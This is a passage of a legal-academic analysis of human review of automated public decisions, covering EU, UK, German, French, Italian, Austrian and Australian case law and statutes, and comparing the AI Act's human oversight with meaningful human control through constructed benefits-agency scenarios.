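The Court had examined human review more closely in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's implementation of an EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines collect when people book flights. Under the directive, each country's passenger information unit automatically compares these data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review every match individually before the unit passes it on to the police, and the police may not make a decision that harms the passenger solely because of the automated match.

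Human review is compulsory in this system, and the figures before the Court showed why. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people whom the software flagged turned out on review to be false matches, so the officials were evidently not approving whatever they received. The figure does not show how many of the matches they confirmed were wrong, or how many correct matches they dismissed.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly in the light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its requirements for the review are more detailed than anything in the guidelines on Article 22:

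- Countries must set clear and precise rules to guide the officials who review matches.
- The officials need objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates.
- The unit must keep records of the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The police must give the result of the human review priority over the automated result.

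The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the passenger may be unable to challenge the match effectively in court.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites the passenger case and SCHUFA as rulings in which meaningful human intervention contributed to the fairness of automated decisions. That description fits the passenger case well but SCHUFA less well, because the Court in SCHUFA did not assess anyone's review and did not need to decide what a good review would involve.

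### The Amsterdam drivers

An appeal court in the Netherlands examined what human reviewers had done when Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers, most of them in the UK. Uber's software had detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that the deactivations were automated decisions. Uber replied that specialists on its risk team in Kraków had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account.

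The Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and found that the human contribution had been little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before Uber dismissed them.

Both courts considered the same process, which on paper involved two human reviewers. They reached opposite results largely because the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had contributed. An agency that relies on a written procedure to prove meaningful intervention risks having its evidence rejected for the same reason. The ruling concerns a private company and does not bind courts in other countries, but the GDPR test is the same for public bodies.

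The regulators' test does not include hearing the person affected, although the appeal court considered it relevant that this had not happened. In public administration, duties to hear people and to give reasons often exist independently of data protection law.

### The UK puts "meaningful" into statute

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act puts the regulators' word "meaningful" into law without defining it. It only requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A fraud score is a form of profiling, so the more a suspension depends on the score, the harder it is to call the caseworker's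 involvement meaningful. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA.

Ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could give agencies a much clearer standard than the guidelines do. They could also allow a government that automates its own decisions to declare, subject to Parliament's approval, that its reviewers' involvement is meaningful.

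The Act also changed the rule on solely automated decisions, which were previously prohibited unless an exception applied. It now generally permits them, provided that the organisation informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, which will cover many decisions about disability benefits. Police forces may withhold the safeguards in some circumstances, for example to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

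In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says reviewers should play an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It identifies two ways decision support can unintentionally become solely automated: automation bias, and outputs that reviewers cannot interpret. An agency could therefore give a caseworker full authority to override a system's score and still not provide meaningful human intervention, because she does not understand the score.

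### The EU has not changed Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission published a proposal called the Digital Omnibus, which would have changed Article 22. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may take them. It would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal was separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's deadlines and did not affect Article 22.

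AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism. The effect on public agencies would probably have been smaller than these criticisms suggest, because the proposal still allowed such decisions only under the same three exceptions, and an agency would still have needed a law with safeguards.

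The member states soon retreated from the proposal. The Council's first compromise text, from February 2026, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the disputes it describes concern cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* also lists no change to Article 22 among the main points.

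The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. Rudl expected Parliament's position in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, a December update from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that splits in the largest party group have since halted the talks. Parliament and the Council cannot begin negotiations until Parliament has a position, so Article 22 still has its original wording.

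### How a reviewer can remove protection

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision in which a person is meaningfully involved, so the claimant loses the rights attached to that article. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added to the process.

| | Solely automated decision | Decision with meaningful human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency needs | A law that authorises the automation and contains safeguards, unless another exception applies | An ordinary legal basis for using the data |
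| Information about the logic involved | The claimant is entitled to it | No entitlement under these GDPR provisions |
| Human intervention and a chance to contest | The claimant is entitled to both | No entitlement under Article 22 |
| Accuracy, fairness and access to one's own data | Required | Required |

This arrangement makes sense if the reviewer does her job, because the claimant has then already received what the safeguards are meant to provide. If she reviews the case in name only, the claimant gets neither a real decision by a person nor the right to ask for one.

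Nominal human review can also be the least work for the agency. Suppose software proposes 1,000 suspensions a month and a proper review takes half an hour, so reviewing every case would take 500 hours. If the agency automated the suspensions openly and 100 claimants asked for a human review, it would need 50 hours, as well as a law authorising the process and notices to everyone affected. A clerk who spends one minute approving each suspension would need about 17 hours, and the agency could claim that Article 22 does not apply. The incentive is weaker in the UK, where agencies can now automate most decisions openly if they provide the safeguards, so a nominal reviewer saves them less work.

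Defenders of Article 22 can reply that the clerk would not help the agency in court. The guidelines rule out fabricated involvement, the Amsterdam court did not accept Uber's two-person procedure as sufficient, and SCHUFA shows that a score can be a decision regardless of who handles it afterwards. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles, so an agency takes a risk if it keeps no evidence of what its reviewers do.

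This is a good answer once a case reaches a court or a regulator. Before that, the claimant has to suspect that the official named on her letter did not really decide, and an agency that classifies its decisions as human will not tell her about the automation or its logic under Article 22. The Uber drivers had a union's support and still lost at first instance. Because Article 22 is a prohibition that nobody has to invoke, a data protection authority can investigate without waiting for a complaint. It would be better placed than any single claimant to discover that one clerk approved 1,000 suspensions in 17 hours.

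## The responsible decision-maker in administrative law

Data protection law depends heavily on whether a person took part in a decision, while administrative law, which governs public authorities, focuses more on who had the legal power to make the decision and whether they used that power properly. Its main rules are older than computers and broadly similar in most democracies, though the details differ. An agency that suspends someone's benefit needs a power conferred by law, and whoever holds that power may not delegate it without permission. Where the law leaves the agency a choice, someone has to make it. The claimant can normally give her side before the decision, receive reasons for it and ask a court to review it.

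The AI Act leaves most questions about the responsible decision-maker to national law. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* (Mir, 2024) lists issues that the Act does not directly address, including the legal basis an authority needs before it automates decisions, the use of software for discretionary decisions, the reasons an authority can give when its software is opaque, and how effectively a court can review the outcome.

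### Power and delegation

German constitutional theory requires an unbroken chain of legitimacy from the voters to every exercise of state power. Parliament passes the law, a minister answers to parliament, and officials answer to the minister. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) point out in *Germany* that a fully automated decision is also an exercise of state power, so the chain has to extend to it.

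In Britain, officials have taken decisions in their minister's name since long before the courts approved the practice in *Carltona* (1943). The court relied on the minister's responsibility to Parliament for those officials. A program cannot answer to a minister, so legislators have sometimes expressly provided for decisions by computers. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 treats certain computer decisions as those of the agency.

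Delegation can also happen without anyone noticing. Suppose an agency buys fraud-scoring software and keeps the supplier's default threshold, so benefit payments stop when a claimant's score reaches 70. Parliament gave the agency the power to decide when to suspend a benefit, but an engineer at the supplier made that decision. If the software then adjusts the threshold by itself, no person has chosen the new one.

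In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed authorities to base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). Senators had argued that self-learning programs would in effect take over the authorities' rule-making power. The Council upheld the law because it only permitted software to apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. It also ruled that an algorithm could not be the sole basis for a decision if it could revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A French agency could therefore automate a suspension at a score of 70, for example, provided that the agency itself had set that threshold.

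### Whether a decision needs a mind

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that its sender had not read. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. An official discussed the request with him and then keyed details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the tax office would accept about A$839,000 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

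All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest required someone to reach a conclusion about it and then express that conclusion outwardly. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. There had been no decision, so the tax office was free to make one that differed from the letter.

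Justice Kerr dissented. He would have considered whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the letter as a decision. Otherwise an authority could disown what it had put in writing by citing what its official had been thinking. He added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", since computers already make some decisions without human mental input. The majority called the circumstances unusual and expected few similar cases, which Kerr doubted. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

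*Pintarich* is limited authority on automation because a person chose the template and typed in the figures, and the majority accepted that its general statement about decisions might not apply to every issue. If a court did apply that statement to a fully automated suspension, and no statute treated the computer's output as the agency's decision, the claimant might struggle to challenge the suspension under a statute that provides for review of "decisions". A claimant whom the same computer had awarded a benefit might also lose it, as Pintarich lost his settlement. Requiring a mental process is supposed to protect people from machines, but in *Pintarich* it allowed the agency to avoid being bound by its own letter.

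Austria's Constitutional Court had taken nearly the opposite view in 1987. According to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to a 2026 ministerial draft, the court held that the constitution does not require a decision to be traceable to what went on in a particular person's mind. The decision must name the authority responsible for it, and that authority must really have caused it and be able to exert a "determining influence" on the automated process. In 1980 the court had described two ways to meet such a requirement. Either the competent official approves the printout, or the legal decision-maker approves the program, which must leave the computer staff no latitude. In the second case, the decision-maker deliberates once about the program, without considering individual claimants.

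This seems the better approach, because German law already accepts official acts that nobody consciously decided on in the individual case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the examples of traffic lights, which count as general administrative orders, and of permits that an applicant receives automatically when the authority misses a deadline. A red light is binding even though no official has considered the individual driver.

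Machine learning makes a single approval harder to justify. An official who approves a set of rules can know in advance what they will produce, but approving a trained model does not give her that knowledge. The Austrian draft would therefore require an authority to understand the system well enough to make an informed forecast of its results, to document a test phase, and to test the system and have it approved again when it changes. As a rule, the system would not be allowed to keep changing how it produces results on its own. Like the philosophers' tracing condition, these requirements mean that someone must understand what the system can do before relying on it.

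### Discretion and section 35a

An official who has discretion may follow a general policy, but not so rigidly that no case could be an exception. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen* (1970), the Board of Trade refused investment grants for items costing less than £25, a rule any computer could apply. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the Board had been willing to listen to the company's argument for an exception. A program that rejected every claim for items under £25 and offered no way to reach a person would apply the same policy unlawfully.

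Germany dealt with the problem by restricting full automation. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), as the text on Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* shows. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass. The legislature, not the agency, therefore selects the procedures suitable for automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few in practice, such as broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

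The second condition does not match what software can do. A law may require a permit unless a "prevailing public interest" stands in the way. In German legal theory, that phrase leaves the authority no discretion, because a court can fully review how the authority applies it. Yet no simple program could apply it. Conversely, an authority may have discretion on paper but only one lawful option in the circumstances, and automation may then be permissible. Internal guidelines that commit officials in advance to using their discretion in a certain way are a borderline case.

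Benefits come under a different code, whose section 31a permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This is a looser rule, and tax law contains a similar one. Bavaria's 2022 digital law also drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions. Instead, it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer people advice and a hearing by non-digital means. The Austrian draft would also allow authorities to automate discretionary decisions if they can settle in advance how to use their discretion.

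None of these German provisions strongly restricts decision support. Section 35a prohibits an agency from letting software exercise discretion alone, but it doesn't prevent software from recommending an outcome to an official who has discretion and has stopped using it. The official's failure to exercise discretion is also unlawful and is a ground for annulment in German law. But it is much harder to detect than a fully automated decision, because the file contains an official's name and a plausible outcome.

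Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held in April 2019 (judgment 2270) that authorities cannot leave discretion to software but can exercise it when they design the software. The court ruled for teachers whom a ministry's software had assigned to posts far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences. In December 2019, in judgment 8472 and two companion rulings, it found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion.

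This is convincing when the designers could foresee the relevant circumstances. Officials designing a system for teachers can decide whether length of service should outrank distance from home. But they cannot weigh a circumstance nobody thought of, such as a teacher's care for a disabled parent, so someone has to be able to consider it later.

### A hearing and reasons

A hearing gives the claimant a chance to correct the file. Automation threatens that chance because an online form accepts only the answers its designers expected. Section 28 of the German Act lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions using automatic equipment, and section 39 relaxes the duty to give reasons for such decisions. Both exceptions date from 1976, when typing out individual explanations was expensive. One leading commentary calls the exception to the duty to give reasons "dead law", and Fraenkel-Haeberle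 and Langer think the exception for hearings also needs revision.

When Germany introduced section 35a, it also added a counterbalancing duty. An authority using automatic equipment must consider facts supplied by a person that are relevant to her case and that the automated procedure would not have picked up. The tax return has a special section where taxpayers can ask for an official to look at their case. The general and social codes contain the duty but no such mechanism, so a claimant may have a right to have the authority consider her circumstances but no place on the form to describe them.

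Reasons for a decision let the claimant decide whether to appeal and let a court see how the authority reached its result. In its 2018 decision, the French Constitutional Council made such reasons a condition of full automation. The authority must master the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the claimant, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to her. An authority cannot meet this requirement by publishing source code that its own staff do not understand. If it cannot disclose the algorithm's main features without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

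The Italian court was equally strict, requiring authorities to make the algorithm fully knowable, including who wrote it, what data it uses and which priorities it applies, in terms that people and judges can understand. A software company could not rely on confidentiality, because it had accepted the need for transparency by putting its product at the service of public power. This goes further than the EU Court of Justice did in Dun & Bradstreet, where it left trade secrets for a court to weigh.

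### Review by a person and by a court

The Italian rulings also contain something close to a rule on human oversight. Drawing on Article 22 of the GDPR, the Council of State held that the decision-making process must include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated result, and that responsibility for the result must lie with the body that holds the legal power. These holdings cover much of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires of a system's design, and they came more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act.

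In France, someone who contests a fully automated decision with the authority is entitled to a new one that does not rely exclusively on the algorithm. The Austrian draft would go further by letting people opt out at the start of a procedure and object to a fully automated decision without giving a reason. An objection would cancel the decision, and a human official would have to decide the case. The barrier to objecting is very low, though the claimant still has to notice the letter and act within the time limit.

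The usefulness of court review depends on the remedy. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that if a German authority automates a decision under section 35a without a law that permits it, scholars generally consider the decision unlawful but not void. The breach may have no consequences, because courts disregard procedural errors that clearly did not affect the outcome. Where the law leaves no discretion, a correct decision would usually have been the same whoever made it, so the requirement for a permitting law has its weakest sanction in these cases, which are the ones parliament wrote it for. If the authority automates a decision that did involve discretion, the defect is more serious and may make the decision void.

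### Whether a new concept is necessary

A sceptic could therefore argue that public law needs neither "human oversight" nor "meaningful human control". Public law already identifies the body that must answer for a suspended benefit, however many suppliers contributed to the software. A court can annul the suspension and make the agency decide again, remedies that the AI Act does not give the claimant. Public law's duties apply whether or not a system counts as AI or as high-risk, so they also cover a crude comparison of two figures like the one in Robodebt. Italy's judges adapted public law to algorithms without waiting for a new statute.

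The argument is strong on responsibility and remedies but weaker on prevention. Suppose a faulty score leads to 1,000 wrongful suspensions, and 20 claimants go to court and win. The other 980 remain without their money unless the agency chooses to review their cases, and the court has no occasion to ask how often the score is wrong. Administrative law has some duties that apply in advance, such as Bavaria's regular checks, but they are recent.

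It is also hard to prove that an official never reached a real decision. The *Pintarich* majority said that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. A claimant who suspects that her caseworker never opened the file also needs evidence, but she doesn't have the agency's records. Courts commonly presume that officials acted properly unless someone shows otherwise, a presumption that made more sense when officials had to put some effort into producing a decision letter.

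Many uses of software also involve no formal decision. Mir gives the example of an emergency service that does not send an ambulance. The caller receives no letter or reasons, and there is no decision to annul, but the AI Act's duties still apply to the system that ranked the call. Those duties apply whether software takes a decision or only materially influences one, whereas section 35a no longer applies once an official takes part.

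The hardest question is whether institutional responsibility is enough. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, objected that the draft attributes automated decisions only to "the authority", and insisted that final responsibility must lie with a human being. Administrative lawyers have long accepted institutional responsibility, because a claimant wants her money back and does not need to know which person was at fault. But an institution can be answerable for software that nobody in it understands. The tracing condition would rule that out, since it requires at least one person who understands the system and recognises their responsibility for it.

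Italy's AI law of September 2025, no. 132, allows public authorities to use AI only to support their decisions and makes the human decision-maker solely responsible for them. This formally answers ÖRAK's objection, but it does not give an official with 200 recommendations a day the time to judge any of them. If she is solely responsible for whatever she signs, she could easily become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

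Other governments are moving towards more automation. Austria's has since sent its bill to parliament, and the text published by the Austrian Parliament would require authorities to list online the matters they decide fully automatically. In an open letter, the digital rights group epicenter.works accepted full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but objected that the draft did not take enough account of how differently large language models work. In Germany, the federal government's modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to the industry association Bitkom. The government planned to bring a bill to develop the Administrative Procedure Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to its progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026).

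Australia has planned a general framework for automated government decisions since the royal commission on Robodebt recommended one in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025, asking about safeguards, notice to the people affected and ways to challenge decisions. Separately, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

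A general statute could reverse the effect of *Pintarich* with one clause treating a computer's output as the agency's decision. Claimants could then rely on the letters they receive and challenge them in court. But the clause would also let an agency adopt every output as its own without anyone having examined the system. The statute would therefore also need to require agencies to test the software before using it and to reopen similar cases when a court finds an error in one.

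## How oversight and control differ

Many writers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) says the AI Act relies on "the premise that the human stays in control", then discusses the skills people need to oversee AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* covers tracking and tracing, the philosophical conditions for control, under the heading of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, came out of a seminar called "Challenges of Human Oversight: Achieving Human Control of AI-Based Systems".

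Treating oversight and control as the same thing does little harm in general discussion, since effective oversight gives people some control. It causes problems when an agency has to show what it has done, because evidence that staff could have stopped a system doesn't show who decided to suspend a particular benefit.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticise earlier authors for confusing control with oversight, and distinguish the two by timing and level. They define control as technical and management measures that prevent failures before or during use, and oversight as work done afterwards or at the policy level, mainly to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to avoid more. For example, a cap on how much software may deduct from a benefit would be control, and an annual audit would be oversight.

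This distinction is useful for managers, but it doesn't match the one between oversight in the AI Act and control in the weapons debate. Article 14's stop button works during use, so pressing it would count as control for Manheim and Homewood. A cap on deductions would also count as control even if nobody at the agency understood it, although it would then fail the tracing condition. They also admit that the classification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An inspector at the end of a production line oversees the line if he is treated as separate from it, but is part of its control if the two count as one system.

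### The two concepts side by side

The table compares oversight under the AI Act with control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, because the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) never adopted a definition.

| | Human oversight | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | A high-risk system | A decision and whatever produces it, including software, rules and staff |
| Who must provide it | People whom the agency assigns, with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The people whose reasons the decision should follow, and someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it |
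| When | While the system is in use, with measures the provider has prepared | Before or during use |
| Ability or exercise | The ability to understand, override and stop the system is enough | The decision must actually respond to the relevant reasons, so an unused power to change it is not enough |
| Purpose | Less risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | Decisions that follow the right reasons, including legal ones, and that someone can answer for |
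| What follows if it is missing | A breach of the Act, with possible fines | No penalty under that name, but doubt about whether the decision should stand or the system should run |

The row on ability and exercise needs qualifying, because neither concept requires a person to act in every case. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer who watches and never intervenes still matters if she would have prevented a faulty output. Tracking also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. But the test for oversight is whether someone would notice and correct an error if the software made one, while the test for control is whether the decision would have been different if the claimant's circumstances had differed in some way that matters.

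An agency can pass one test and fail the other. Its staff may catch every case where a fraud score departs from its specification, even though the specification doesn't account for people's reasons for moving house. Or its software may follow the law perfectly, but nobody would be able to notice if it stopped.

Oversight and control also have different purposes. Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and new software that cut wrongful suspensions from 80 a month to 50 would do that. But if nobody could explain why the remaining 50 people lost their money, or answer for it, the agency would have no better control than before. Baum and Laux acknowledge this limit in their own definition of an overseer. They describe the definition as more minimal than tracking and tracing because it does not depend on a theory of moral responsibility, and they see the literature on meaningful human control as a complement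 to it.

The consequences of lacking oversight or control follow from these purposes. Under Chapter XII of the AI Act, deployers can be fined for breaching their duties, including human oversight, although each member state decides how far this applies to its own public authorities. A fine does not restore anyone's benefit. A lack of control carries no such penalty, but it is an objection to the decision itself. Administrative law already treats some decisions as invalid because the wrong body made them, or because an official never used the discretion the law gave her.

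### Why the regimes do not meet in law

Courts applying the AI Act will not have to choose between Article 14 and the rules on autonomous weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity uses them (reproduced in *Article 2*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Recital 24* bases this exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the role of public international law in military matters.

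The word "exclusively" keeps some military technology within the Act. If an army lends its image-recognition software to the border police, even temporarily, the Act covers the police use, but it does not cover an army's use of software that a civilian agency developed. Article 14 can therefore require human oversight of the same program in one office and not in another.

The boundary of national security is harder to draw. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches, even if the state's aim is national security. It is not obvious how this fits with the AI Act's exclusion, which applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

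Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, compares the Act with the weapons talks and argues that its military exclusion reflects the division of powers between the EU and its members, not a different ethics. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, adds a commercial motive, reporting that some governments secured late changes to the Act's scope because they feared for the competitiveness of European companies. However, the Commission's 2021 proposal had already excluded systems for exclusively military use.

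Kowalczewska finds two ideas in both fields: some uses of AI are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and people cannot hand their responsibility to a machine. Her main evidence is a "two-tier" proposal that Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden made in 2022. Much as the AI Act prohibits certain systems, the proposal would rule out weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would regulate the rest. According to Kowalczewska, these states understood "appropriate human control" to include oversight throughout a weapon's life, from testing and legal review to limits on its targets, area and time of operation. The seven governments thus explained control partly in terms of oversight, which supports her view that the fields are converging.

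She also notes that the weapons debate focuses more on the user, especially the commander, while the Act focuses more on the provider. She treats this as a slight difference, but it seems large, because a commander decides whether to carry out a particular attack, whereas a software provider never sees the claimant. Her ethical argument is also less consistent than it first appears, because she later attributes the different prohibitions to "distinct ethical foundations" in peace and war. The division of powers explains why Article 2(3) exists, but it doesn't show that soldiers and caseworkers should have the same role.

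In 2024, Kowalczewska expected states to agree soon on the substance of rules for military AI and to take longer over their legal form. She was right about the form, which the Review Conference of November 2026 left open, but too optimistic about the substance, since the GGE's final report dropped many safeguards.

Others want to apply the lessons of the AI Act to the armed forces. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the Act's focus on specific risks, its involvement of many stakeholders and an oversight body that gathers information. She also wants the EU to harmonise its civilian and military rules. Torregrosa Basco proposes an EU framework for military AI that uses the Act's risk categories, but accepts that a comprehensive framework would probably need a treaty change. She mentions "meaningful human oversight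 and human control" as ways to keep people accountable, without distinguishing them.

### Four constructed cases

Four imaginary arrangements in a benefits agency show where the concepts separate.

In one office, a trained fraud-scoring model suspends 10,000 payments a month without anyone's approval. A supervisor can see how many payments are suspended each hour and can press a button to halt the suspensions. She cannot open the files, and nobody tells her about errors or appeals. She has neither oversight nor control. The button gives her one of the five abilities in Article 14, but she has no basis for deciding when to use it. Manheim and Homewood argue that any form of oversight requires the ability to detect failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that oversight can become "formal compliance rather than substantive control", and recommends giving reviewers real-time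 access to logs, test results and system documentation.

If the supervisor's screen also showed that successful appeals had doubled in a week, she would have a reason to halt the system, and this could be the beginning of real oversight. She still would not control the suspensions, because halting them all would not mean judging any individual case. Without the appeals figure, she has no reason to halt the system. A well-informed supervisor whose system is working properly has no reason either, but she does have oversight, because she would recognise a reason if one arose.

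Suppose a law grants €150 a month for each child under 18 who lives with the claimant. Software reads the population register, applies this rule exactly and makes the payments, with no operator. An official understands the program and accepts responsibility for it. There is control here, because the payments follow the legislature's reasons and someone can answer for them, but there is no oversight. A person who thinks control requires a human decision in each case would disagree, but Wood calls some such definitions "bans in disguise" because no fully autonomous system could satisfy them.

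Approving the program's rules in advance would not be enough for the official to oversee it. Baum and Laux recognise an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, in which people set limits before a system acts, but the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves in its particular setting and revise the limits in response. If nobody can revise them, setting the limits is design rather than oversight. The official would therefore need at least to check the payments and be able to change the program. The AI Act probably would not require this of software that only applies fixed rules.

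Oversight matters even when the rule is perfect. Suppose a court has moved a child from his father's home to his mother's, but the register still shows the old address. The software applies the statute exactly and pays the wrong parent. Control has failed here too, because the payment depends on the register rather than on where the child lives. Without oversight, the agency may not find out until the mother complains.

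In another office, a caseworker reads the file, hears the claimant and records her decision before she sees the fraud score, so the score cannot influence what she records. She controls the decision, but nobody oversees the software. If she may revise the decision after seeing the score, she needs a reason from the file. If she changes it merely because the score differs, the score will have determined the outcome.

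A single disagreement between a caseworker and the score does not show which is wrong, but a record of many could turn this arrangement into oversight. If caseworkers disagreed with the score for 40% of self-employed claimants and 5% of everyone else, someone should investigate why. Baum and Laux recommend making these disagreements visible to counter automation bias.

The caseworker's independence may also fade. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and gradually comes to understand danger the way the system's models represent it. A caseworker who has seen a score after every decision for three years may have learned to predict the score. She would still decide first, but her decision would be a less independent check.

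Finally, suppose the office with 10,000 automatic suspensions replaces its supervisor with a team that reviews a random sample of one file in fifty after the suspensions take effect. The team studies the errors and can have the score changed, but nobody can explain why the score flags a particular claimant. The office then has oversight without control, and the review corrects the system's later behaviour more than the decisions already made.

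Sampling works well for common faults. If 500 of the suspensions are wrong, the team can expect to find about 10 of them among its 200 files, and is almost certain to find at least one. But if a rare fault affects 30 people, the sample has about a 55% chance of including none of them. Even when the team finds the fault, the other people affected get their money back only if the agency looks for them. The team alone also cannot provide the ability to override the output "in any particular situation", which Article 14 requires, because nobody opens 49 of every 50 files.

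Baum and Laux would classify the team differently if the agency delayed every suspension until the sample was complete, because the team could then prevent the harm. But delay alone would not give anyone control over the suspensions. The agency could have both oversight and control if caseworkers decided every case before seeing the score and a sampling team compared their decisions with the score.

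### The argument for control over public decisions

One argument for applying meaningful human control to public decisions is that they can do serious harm. A refused asylum claim can send someone back to persecution, and a suspended benefit can leave a family homeless. A public authority that does this to someone should be able to identify a person or body that made the decision and can explain it. Oversight does not guarantee this, because the sampling team reduces errors without anyone deciding an individual case, and an overseer who could have intervened but did not would satisfy Article 14. On this view, the agency needs control as well as oversight.

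Wilson and colleagues give some support to this argument. They cite the philosopher Eggert, who identified problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility in the debate about meaningful human control of weapons, and they see the same problems in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) also connects worries about accountability, remedies and "digital dehumanisation" in civilian AI with those about weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote their principle against machine decisions with weapons in mind, but it also covers decisions about property, which makes it much more relevant to the work of a benefits agency.

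Wood quotes another reason for starting with the military: a way of controlling AI that is acceptable in war may be at least as acceptable where the risks are lower. This shows only that the method would be sufficient where risks are lower, not that it is needed there. The argument for using it in public decisions has to rest on how serious the decision is, so it is much stronger for asylum and child protection than for parking permits.

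### Appeals, volume and an unsettled idea

Unlike a missile strike, a decision that takes money from a claimant can be reversed on appeal. Manheim and Homewood accept correcting errors afterward where people can detect and reverse them at an acceptable cost, as banks do with some fraudulent transactions. On this view, public agencies need a good appeals process more than control over each decision.

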